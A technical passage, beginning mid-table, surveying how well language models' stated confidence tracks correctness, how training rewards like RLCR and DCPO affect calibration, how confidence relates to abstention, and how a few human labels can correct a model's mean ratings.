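
| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.080 | 0.72 |
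| Model C | 0.41 | 0.169 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings are useless for finding errors because its ten wrong answers have the same 90% rating as the rest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about constant confidence. Model C has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, but it rated all ten of its wrong answers, and no correct ones, at 50%, so anyone who rechecked the 50% answers would find every error.

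The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so it needs a baseline. A model with accuracy p that always reports a confidence of p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here. A model that scores above this baseline would have done better by reporting its average accuracy every time.

In practice, a confidence score can also be badly calibrated and still rank answers usefully. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared seven sources of confidence on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, far worse than the best method's 0.03, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the seven.

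### Near misses on an ordered scale

All three measures treat a judgement as either right or wrong, which suits trivia better than ratings. The two annotators of the Reddit posts differed by 1.7 points on average, so a one-point gap between a model and an annotator may only reflect different rating habits, while a four-point gap usually means that they read the post differently. If only exact matches count as right, both gaps count as the same error, and a model that is often one point off will seem badly overconfident.

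One remedy is to ask for a probability for every point on the scale:

```
For each rating from 1 to 9, give the probability that a careful
human reader would choose it. The nine probabilities must add up
to 100%.
```

Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, use a prompt of this kind and then adjust the confidence in the chosen rating E. Each scale point i gets a weight that falls with its distance from E:

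W(i, E) = 1 / (1 + |i − E|)

The adjusted confidence is the weighted sum of the probabilities, divided by their plain sum. Suppose a model rates two posts 7, with a probability of 0.60 each. The other 0.40 is on 8 for the first post and on 3 for the second. The adjusted confidence is 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80 for the first post and 0.60 + 0.40/5 = 0.68 for the second.

The order is sensible, but the numbers are hard to interpret. When the probabilities add up to one, the adjustment can only raise confidence, and 0.80 is no longer the probability of an exact match or of any other event a researcher could check. On a private set of 314 conversations, the adjustment raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 and reduced ECE from 0.30 to 0.17. But ECE had already been 0.17 before the researchers told the model to reflect on each score.

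Adding up the probabilities within one point of the rating is simpler. This gives 1.00 for the first post and 0.60 for the second, which the researcher can compare with how often readers' ratings fall in that range. The expected distance from the rating, 0.4 points for the first post and 1.6 for the second, is also easy to check, and it counts an error of four points as worse than an error of one.

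### What recent studies found

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and found that models could often evaluate their own answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues reported that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Results from later tests have been much less consistent.

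*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* provides the least favourable evidence from frontier models. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then matched each answer with an age and gender and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal and hedged, so its style suggested an adult writer. In the table, accuracy and mean confidence come from sessions that gave no information about the source of the texts. The spread (standard deviation) and the correlation between confidence and correctness also include three conditions with extra context.

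| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Spread of confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 5.2 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to model A in the worked example. Its average confidence was almost equal to its accuracy, but its individual confidence values gave no indication of which matches were wrong. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, sending low-confidence matches to a human would have been worse than sending randomly chosen ones. Average confidence varied by about 25 points between models, far more than confidence usually varied within one model, so a confidence value was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether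 the match was right.

These correlations come from three texts on one topic, chosen because their style and age conflict. They can't show how well the models' confidence separates easy texts from hard ones in an ordinary collection.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on whether the answer appears in its own message or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the model's earlier message or in the user's, and asked how confident the model was in it. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's message, by 16 points on average with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with verbal labels from "very low"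 to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. For answers in the model's own message, they totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the method. For answers in the user's message, they totaled 135% to 243%, which is better but still far too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which also improved calibration. But three-quarters of the answers shown in the main experiment were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. Calibration also improved on questions without listed options, where this objection is weaker. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the change helps identify errors or just lowers every confidence score. It is still a sensible default for P(True),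 since it only requires rewording the prompt.

The same experiments seem to contradict Tian and colleagues. After instruction tuning, and with the usual chat format, ECE was 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages but only 0.11 to 0.42 for token probabilities. This comparison isn't fair, because the token probabilities of the four options can't add up to more than 100%, whereas the model stated a separate percentage for each option. It is fairer to compare token probabilities before and after tuning. Their ECE was 0.04 to 0.10 before tuning, so tuning made calibration worse in all six models.

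Mason and Anand report that models can be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. They asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters about well-known facts, true but implausible facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), and things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models were most confident when they fabricated plausible answers, and AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. An AUROC of 0.28 means that if you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about 72% of the time.

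The paper gives no table or sample size for this result, so it deserves much less weight than those of the other studies. The paper argues more broadly that one cannot tell from text alone when a model is fabricating, but a consistently reversed signal would be useful. Reversing the scale would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, not far below the 0.76 that the paper reports for a measure based on token probabilities. However, one would need to know the signal's direction in advance, and in the author-age study it was positive for Claude and negative for Grok.

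The most favourable result is from Meyer and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and dropped one question because its answer was disputed.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | Brier, DeepSeek | Brier, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Later question (stated probability) | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
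| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.057 | 0.148 |

The procedure that uses the least compute did very well, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors therefore determines a ninth of its AUROC, and a single wrong answer given the highest confidence of all would have lowered it by up to 0.11. With so few errors, the differences between the first two rows are too small to interpret.

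Brier scores also reflect calibration, which AUROC ignores. Always stating the average accuracy as the confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's answers to the later question scored worse than that baseline, despite an AUROC of 0.920, because its confidence was too low, averaging 78% when its accuracy was 91%.

Agreement among samples did worst at finding errors because a model can repeat the same mistake, so repetition doesn't necessarily show that an answer is correct. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these repeated mistakes was about the origin of the ambulance.

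Meyer and colleagues also found that automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as wrong across the two models, for example "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Such errors matter because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. But the team rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the software had accepted stayed in the data as correct.

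### Why the results diverge

Much of the disagreement between studies about calibration comes from differences in how hard their tasks are. A model that always reported 88% confidence would be within about three points of DeepSeek Flash's accuracy on the trivia questions, but 65 points above DeepSeek V4's accuracy on the author-age task. It would look well calibrated in the first study and severely overconfident in the second.

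Models lower their confidence on harder questions, but often by too little. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a model to be better calibrated, then tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. An ECE measured on one set of texts is therefore a poor guide to the ECE on a set with a different share of hard cases.

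Difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences in AUROC, which is unaffected by the general level of confidence. A narrow range of stated values is one possible cause, because ties between right and wrong answers pull AUROC towards 0.5. In three open models that Wang, Luo and colleagues examined before any further training, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers clustered on the same few high values.

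Confidence scores in a narrow range can still separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 88% to every wrong answer and 89% to every right one would have a perfect AUROC. But when the range is that narrow, a little noise can hide the difference. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answer the same and reworded the follow-up question asking for confidence, confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 80%. Those shifts are about as large as the spread of confidence within most models in the author-age study.

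The type of task probably matters most. On a trivia question, a model that can't recall the answer may have several weak candidates, which can lower its confidence. In the author-age task, formal style made the wrong match look right, so it could also have raised the model's confidence in that match. When a question is about an invented syndrome, any specific answer is wrong, however fluent.

Rating a narrator's beliefs seems closer to the author-age task than to trivia. If a model rates every frightened post as a case of blaming circumstances, the most frightened posts may get both the least accurate ratings and the highest confidence. Stated confidence may also track something other than correctness, such as whether the model will answer or abstain. An AUROC of 0.95 on trivia is therefore a poor guide to the AUROC on the Reddit posts.

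### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's confidence doesn't affect the reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), training the open model Qwen3-8B this way raised its average confidence on a set of competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even as its answers improved.

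Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward, in a method called RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives a reward of p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

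The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. Other penalties can fail even with that reward. Under a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an honest confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

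Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions, then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar questions, Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, correctness reward only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
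| Other datasets, Brier penalty added | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training made calibration almost perfect on similar questions with little loss of accuracy, but it improved discrimination less. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, so most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could have come from learning the average accuracy. On other datasets, the remaining error was large. Prompting was a weak substitute for training, since telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number cut ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

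Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for both goals makes them interfere with each other. In their tests, RLCR reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the confidence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and RLCR reached 56.5%, with similar ECEs (0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR).

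Whether RLCR lowers accuracy may depend on the setup. Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which was slightly more accurate on mathematics with RLCR (65.3%) than with training for correctness alone (64.2%).

DCPO has its own flaw, because its reward can encourage overconfidence. Its target for confidence is a weighted average of the share of sampled answers to the question that were right and whether this particular answer was right. The reward is the negative absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and that target. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right will minimise the average distance by giving the median target, 85%. A squared penalty would favour the mean, 70%, which matches the share of right answers.

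Wang, Luo and colleagues point out that all these rewards share a problem, because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. If the model outputs 95% in 999 of 1,000 samples, training almost never tests the reward for 40%, so it pushes the model only weakly towards that value. Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers per question, assigns each a confidence target using the same kind of average as DCPO, and trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model starts reinforcement learning already using the whole scale.

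Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five training methods tested. With RLCR, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On general reasoning and factual questions, which the training didn't cover, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the improved model would still rank a wrong answer above a right one in more than a quarter of pairs.

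Two methods from October 2026 extend the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on confidence stated about the reasoning as well as about the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) starts from how people use confidence. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if its confidence c is at least p, gains 1 − p if the answer is right, and loses p if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

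∫₀ᶜ (y − p) dp = c·y − c²/2

which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for users whose thresholds are unknown, while the new method, RLEC, rewards the score at a specified threshold.

These methods all depend on answers that software can mark right or wrong. For ratings, the nearest equivalent is a match with a human label, and human labels vary. A model trained to predict whether its rating falls within one point of one annotator's would learn both how well it reads the post and how predictable that annotator is. Low confidence could then mean either that the model has probably misread the narrator or that careful readers would disagree about the post.

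## Interpreting stated confidence and using it with human labels

Stated confidence may also reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer when challenged. Questions with known answers provide the clearest test of this.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran tested it in three steps, each a separate call to the model:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question, giving only the number of an option.
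2. It saw the question and its answer again, and chose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
3. It saw the question and its answer once more, and either committed to showing the answer to a user or abstained.

The confidence prompt didn't mention abstaining, and the abstention prompt didn't show the stated confidence, so the model couldn't copy one response into the other. For comparison, Kumaran also measured the probability of the answer token, rescaled using separate questions to reduce its calibration error. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question.

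| Model | Stated, SimpleQA | Token, SimpleQA | Stated, MMLU-Pro | Token, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Stated confidence was the weaker guide to correctness in all eight comparisons. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label gave similar results, from 0.50 to 0.68.

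Kumaran then calculated how well the same confidence values predicted the decision in step 3, and took the difference:

decision–truth gap = AUROC(commit or abstain) − AUROC(right or wrong)

The gap was positive for the confidence labels in all eight comparisons, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. It was near zero or negative for token probabilities in seven of the eight. High stated confidence was therefore better evidence that the model would commit to an answer than that the answer was right.

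The decision to answer or abstain was only a rough guide to correctness. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones. It abstained on 72% of the questions when the prompt urged caution and on 35% when Kumaran removed the warning. The gap remained after that change, so it doesn't depend on the model being unusually cautious.

It also appeared in four reasoning models, where it was positive in 15 of 16 comparisons. But token probabilities lose much of their advantage in these models, because the reasoning often determines the answer before the model writes the answer token. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. For a reasoning model, stated confidence may be the best signal available, even though it predicts the model's commitment to an answer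 better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

### Is abstaining just a threshold on confidence?

A gap of this kind can arise even when stated confidence measures only correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on half of the questions and 60% confident on the rest, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the model gets 20% of the high-confidence answers wrong and 60% of the low-confidence answers right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62. The gap is 0.38, larger than any of the eight that Kumaran measured.

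Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it by removing from stated confidence whatever token probabilities can explain. For each model and benchmark, a regression splits stated confidence into two parts:

stated confidence = a + b · token confidence + residual

The part of stated confidence that token confidence couldn't explain still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only at chance level (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy report of the evidence for the answer, this residual would be noise and predict nothing. In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that stated confidence couldn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

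The analysis rules out noise that affects only the model's stated confidence, such as a somewhat arbitrary choice between "likely" and "highly likely", because the residual wouldn't then predict a decision made in a separate call. But the model could misjudge a question in the same way in both calls. It might overestimate the difficulty of a question about an obscure award, which would lower its stated confidence and make it abstain. The residual would then predict abstention and not correctness, although both calls drew on a sincere but mistaken estimate of correctness. Kumaran's version of the objection overlooks this. In that version, the model abstains when its noisy confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise would help predict abstention.

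The experiments don't settle whether stated confidence contains a separate "readiness to commit" or an error that the model repeats. Either way, part of the number is unrelated to whether the answer is right but still affects what the model does next. If a model states 90% confidence and then keeps its answer, the two are not independent evidence that the answer is right.

### Evidence from activations

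Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. On held-out questions, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had answered, reached only 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information that predicts the decision therefore appears only after the model has processed the options and answered.

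The decision probe also did better than all three confidence measures combined, by about 0.12, so the model's internal state contains information about its later behaviour that its stated confidence and token probabilities don't fully capture. A probe can find information that predicts a decision without finding the decision itself, so this result doesn't show that the model had already decided to abstain.

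Kumaran also reports that the directions for decision and correctness were almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the model represents them separately, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

Researchers can test for a causal effect by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Kumaran and four colleagues released in March 2026, reports this test on Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

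The effect is large, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers built it by contrasting questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the "abstain" option with questions on which it was only slightly more probable. The direction could therefore simply represent "answer instead of abstaining". Their analysis of how steering works has the same weakness. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they define that shift partly by the probability of the "abstain" option, which is very close to the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

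Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 mostly avoids this problem. It built the direction from questions with high and low stated confidence, using activations from before any mention of abstaining, and removed the component shared with token confidence. Steering towards low confidence still made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Together with the probe results, this is good evidence that stated confidence and abstention share an internal cause, at least in this model.

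### Applying the cut-off outside the model

Even if confidence influences whether a model answers, the model may not apply a confidence cut-off accurately. *Causal Evidence* also tested this, by telling GPT-4o to abstain unless it was more than T% confident. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but it often did so at thresholds well below its confidence. In the fitted model, when its calibrated token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. The same prompt produced few abstentions in Gemma 3, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases. Thirteen of them made Gemma 3 abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the most effective one.

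Models did even worse when they had to work out the threshold from the cost of an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If c is the model's confidence, answering is worthwhile when

c − (1 − c)·λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties was −0.54 after adjusting for the size of the penalty. The score improved to −0.09 when the researchers ignored the model's own decisions and counted its answers only where its stated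 confidence met the threshold for each penalty. All ten models improved this way, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

These results fit with Kumaran's. Stated confidence can predict which answers a model is more likely to withhold, even if the model doesn't adjust how many it withholds when errors are penalized more heavily. A researcher who wants to send doubtful ratings to a person should therefore collect the confidence values, choose a cut-off by checking a sample against human labels, and apply it in software.

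### When no rating is correct

All of those experiments used questions with a right answer. But when a model rates what the long-COVID narrator believed, "How confident are you?" could mean at least three things, and each needs its own question and its own test.

| Meaning of confidence | Question for the model | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a panel | Out of 100 careful readers of this post, how many would give a rating within one point of {rating}? | The share of actual readers who do |
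| Repeatability | If you rated this post 100 more times with the same instructions, how many ratings would be within one point of {rating}? | The share of actual reruns that are |
| Strength of evidence | From 0 (no relevant evidence) to 100 (stated outright), how clearly does the post show what the narrator believed? | Readers' ratings of clarity, or the effect of editing the post |

One post could reasonably get very different answers to these questions. Suppose a model rates the long-COVID post 7 in 19 of 20 runs, while half of a panel rate it 9 and the other half 5. Repeatability is high, but no reader is within one point of the model. The evidence could also be fairly strong, since the narrator says a lot about the illness. The readers may differ only over whether someone who never explicitly blames circumstances can blame them "completely".

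To score predictions of panel agreement, a researcher can use the Brier score, with the share of panel readers who agree in place of the right-or-wrong outcome. Even a perfect prediction won't score zero, because a small panel is a random sample of readers. If 60% of all readers would agree with a rating, the share among five readers has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048. The researcher should therefore compare the model's error with the error from predicting the average share for every post.

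Models can do worse than such a constant. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), two small models labeled texts as sarcastic or not, positive or negative, and offensive or not, and gave each label a confidence between 50% and 100%. The study converted each response into a predicted share of annotators, so "sarcastic" with 80% confidence predicts that 80% of annotators would call the text sarcastic. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual shares. The row for a constant 50% is approximate because it is calculated from the average level of agreement in each dataset.

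| | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Always 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on disagreement | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On sarcasm, both zero-shot models were much further from the annotators than a constant 50% would have been. On the other tasks they were only slightly closer than that constant, except for Qwen3-8B on offensiveness. Wrong labels account for some of the distance, and Qwen3-8B labelled fewer than half of the sarcasm texts correctly. If 76% of annotators call a text sarcastic, a label of "not sarcastic" with 60% confidence is off by 0.36, whereas a label of "sarcastic" with 90% confidence is off by 0.14. The measure therefore depends on the quality of both the label and the confidence.

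The prompt is also partly responsible. It instructed the models to base their confidence on "the clarity and completeness of the evidence", but the researchers scored that confidence as a prediction of how annotators would divide. A model could follow the instruction well and still score poorly, for instance on a text with plenty of clear evidence for both labels. Models trained on human disagreement learned the meaning the researchers intended. A prompt that asked directly for a prediction of annotator disagreement would have been a fairer zero-shot test.

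Repeatability is the easiest of the three to measure, because the researcher can rerun the prompt instead of asking the model to predict what would happen. But it is a poor substitute for panel agreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. They measured the spread of the labels by their entropy:

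H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of labels that name emotion k. Entropy is zero if every label is the same, and 0.97 if five annotators split three to two. The correlation between the entropy of a model's labels and that of the human labels was only 0.20 to 0.24, and GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than two open models with 8 billion parameters.

Each comment had three to five annotators, so the human figures are noisy, which would lower any correlation. But a much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, so noise can't explain all of the shortfall. People may still disagree about a comment that the model labels the same way 40 times.

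Strength of evidence is the hardest to check because no later event shows whether the model was right. Readers can rate the clarity of each post on the same scale. A researcher can also delete the sentence that best shows what the narrator believed, or add one that states it outright, and count how often the model's score moves in the right direction. If the score doesn't move, the model is probably responding to something else, such as the post's length or fluency.

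A probability given with a yes-or-no verdict is also ambiguous. A 60% probability that a summary is coherent could mean that the summary is probably coherent, or that it is moderately coherent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) in effect uses the second reading, because it correlates the probabilities of 16 models with experts' graded ratings of summaries. With a prompt that warned against overconfidence and had the model debate with itself, this correlation depended less on how far the experts agreed with each other than it did with a plain rubric. This helps if the probability serves as a rating, but it is little evidence of whether researchers could use a low probability to detect disagreement among experts. For graded ratings, asking separately for the rating and the confidence avoids the ambiguity.

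### Correcting a mean rating with a few human labels

Many studies need an average more than individual ratings. For these studies, a small set of human labels can remove the model's average error, regardless of how its stated confidence is interpreted.

Suppose a model has rated 1,000 situations with a mean of 6.2. The researcher picks 100 of them at random, and people rate those on the same scale. If Mᵢ is the model's rating and Hᵢ the human rating, the corrected mean is

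corrected mean = mean of M over all 1,000 + mean of (H − M) over the 100

If the human ratings are 0.7 points lower on average, the corrected mean is 6.2 − 0.7 = 5.5.

The uncertainty comes from having human labels for only 100 situations. With N situations, n of them labelled, and a standard deviation s for the differences, the standard error is

SE = √[(1 − n/N) · s²/n]

If s is 1.5 points, the standard error is √(0.9 × 2.25/100) = 0.14, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2 to 5.8. The factor 1 − n/N applies when the study is only about these 1,000 situations. If they are a random sample from a larger population, the researcher should add the variance of the human ratings divided by N inside the square root. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error rises to 0.16.

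Averaging the 100 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.19. In this example, using the model's ratings reduces the error about as much as adding 65 human labels would. That benefit isn't guaranteed, because if the model's ratings and the human ratings are equally spread out, the differences between them vary less than the human ratings only when their correlation is above 0.5. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the Reddit labels was 0.39, so this correction could have made the estimate noisier than using the human labels alone.

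The remedy is to give the model's ratings a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected mean = λ · (mean of M over all N) + mean of (H − λM) over the n

Setting λ = 0 leaves the model out of the estimate, and λ = 1 gives the simple correction. The standard error is smallest when λ equals the covariance of H and M divided by the variance of M, which the researcher can estimate from the labelled situations. When N is much larger than n and the correlation between H and M is r, this choice of λ is equivalent to having 1/(1 − r²) times as many human labels. A correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to having about 18% more labels, and a correlation of 0.70 to having nearly twice as many.

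Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used GPT-4o's zero-shot labels without correction to estimate five quantities, such as the share of left-leaning articles in a set of news texts. The 90% confidence intervals should have contained the value from the full set of human labels about 90% of the time, but they did so for only one quantity. For the other four, they contained it between 0% and 69% of the time. The 0% came from classifying headlines about global warming, the task on which GPT-4o agreed best with people. GPT-4o's labels suggested that headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern, while the human labels suggested they were less likely to.

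A similar problem can affect comparisons between groups of situations. If the model rates one group 1.2 points too high and another 0.2 points too high, subtracting the average error of 0.7 from both leaves a false difference of one point. Each group needs its own random sample of labels and its own correction. Subtracting 0.7 also doesn't make a single rating accurate, because the error on a particular post may be far from the average.

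Annotators shouldn't see the model's ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model scored significantly better against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions than against independent labels. When human labels are used to correct a model's mean rating, this influence shrinks the average difference between the labels and the ratings. If the true difference is −0.7 and the annotators move halfway towards the model, the researcher will measure −0.35 and report a mean of 5.85, and the standard error won't reflect the bias.

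### Using confidence to choose which items people label

With random sampling, most human labels go to situations that the model probably rates well. If the model's stated confidence shows where the large errors are, labelling more of the low-confidence situations makes the estimate more precise. But the labelled situations then no longer represent the whole set, so they need to be weighted.

Suppose the model has low confidence in 250 of the 1,000 situations and high confidence in the other 750, and the researcher draws 50 at random from each group. A low-confidence situation has a 1 in 5 chance of selection and a high-confidence situation has a 1 in 15 chance. Each label should count in inverse proportion to its chance, so a low-confidence label stands for 5 situations and a high-confidence label stands for 15. If the average differences are −1.6 and −0.4, the weighted average is

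(50 × 5 × (−1.6) + 50 × 15 × (−0.4)) / 1,000 = −0.7

and the corrected mean is 5.5 again. The unweighted average of the 100 differences would be −1.0, which would give 5.2.

Gligorić and colleagues use a general version of this estimate. Let πᵢ be the probability that people label item i, and let ξᵢ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σᵢ [λMᵢ + (Hᵢ − λMᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Since ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the average value of ξᵢ/πᵢ is 1. The average of each term is therefore λMᵢ + Hᵢ − λMᵢ = Hᵢ. The model's rating and the selection probability both cancel out, however wrong the rating is or badly chosen the probability. This requires only that the researcher knows every πᵢ and that none of them is zero. Labeling only the low-confidence items gives the other items a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot correct the estimate.

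Confidence values that are poorly related to the errors can still make the estimate less precise. In the example, suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 2.4 among the low-confidence situations and 0.8 among the rest. Choosing situations by confidence then gives a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for 100 labels drawn at random from the whole set. If confidence were unrelated to the errors, with the same overall spread in both groups, choosing by confidence would give a standard error of 0.16, which is worse than random sampling, although the estimate would still be right on average.

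To reduce that risk, Gligorić and colleagues train a small model, as human labels arrive, to predict the squared error from the stated confidence. They then set each πᵢ in proportion to the square root of the predicted error. This works even if the confidence values aren't calibrated. It would work even if higher confidence went with larger errors, as it did for some models in the author-age study, because the small model would learn that relationship.

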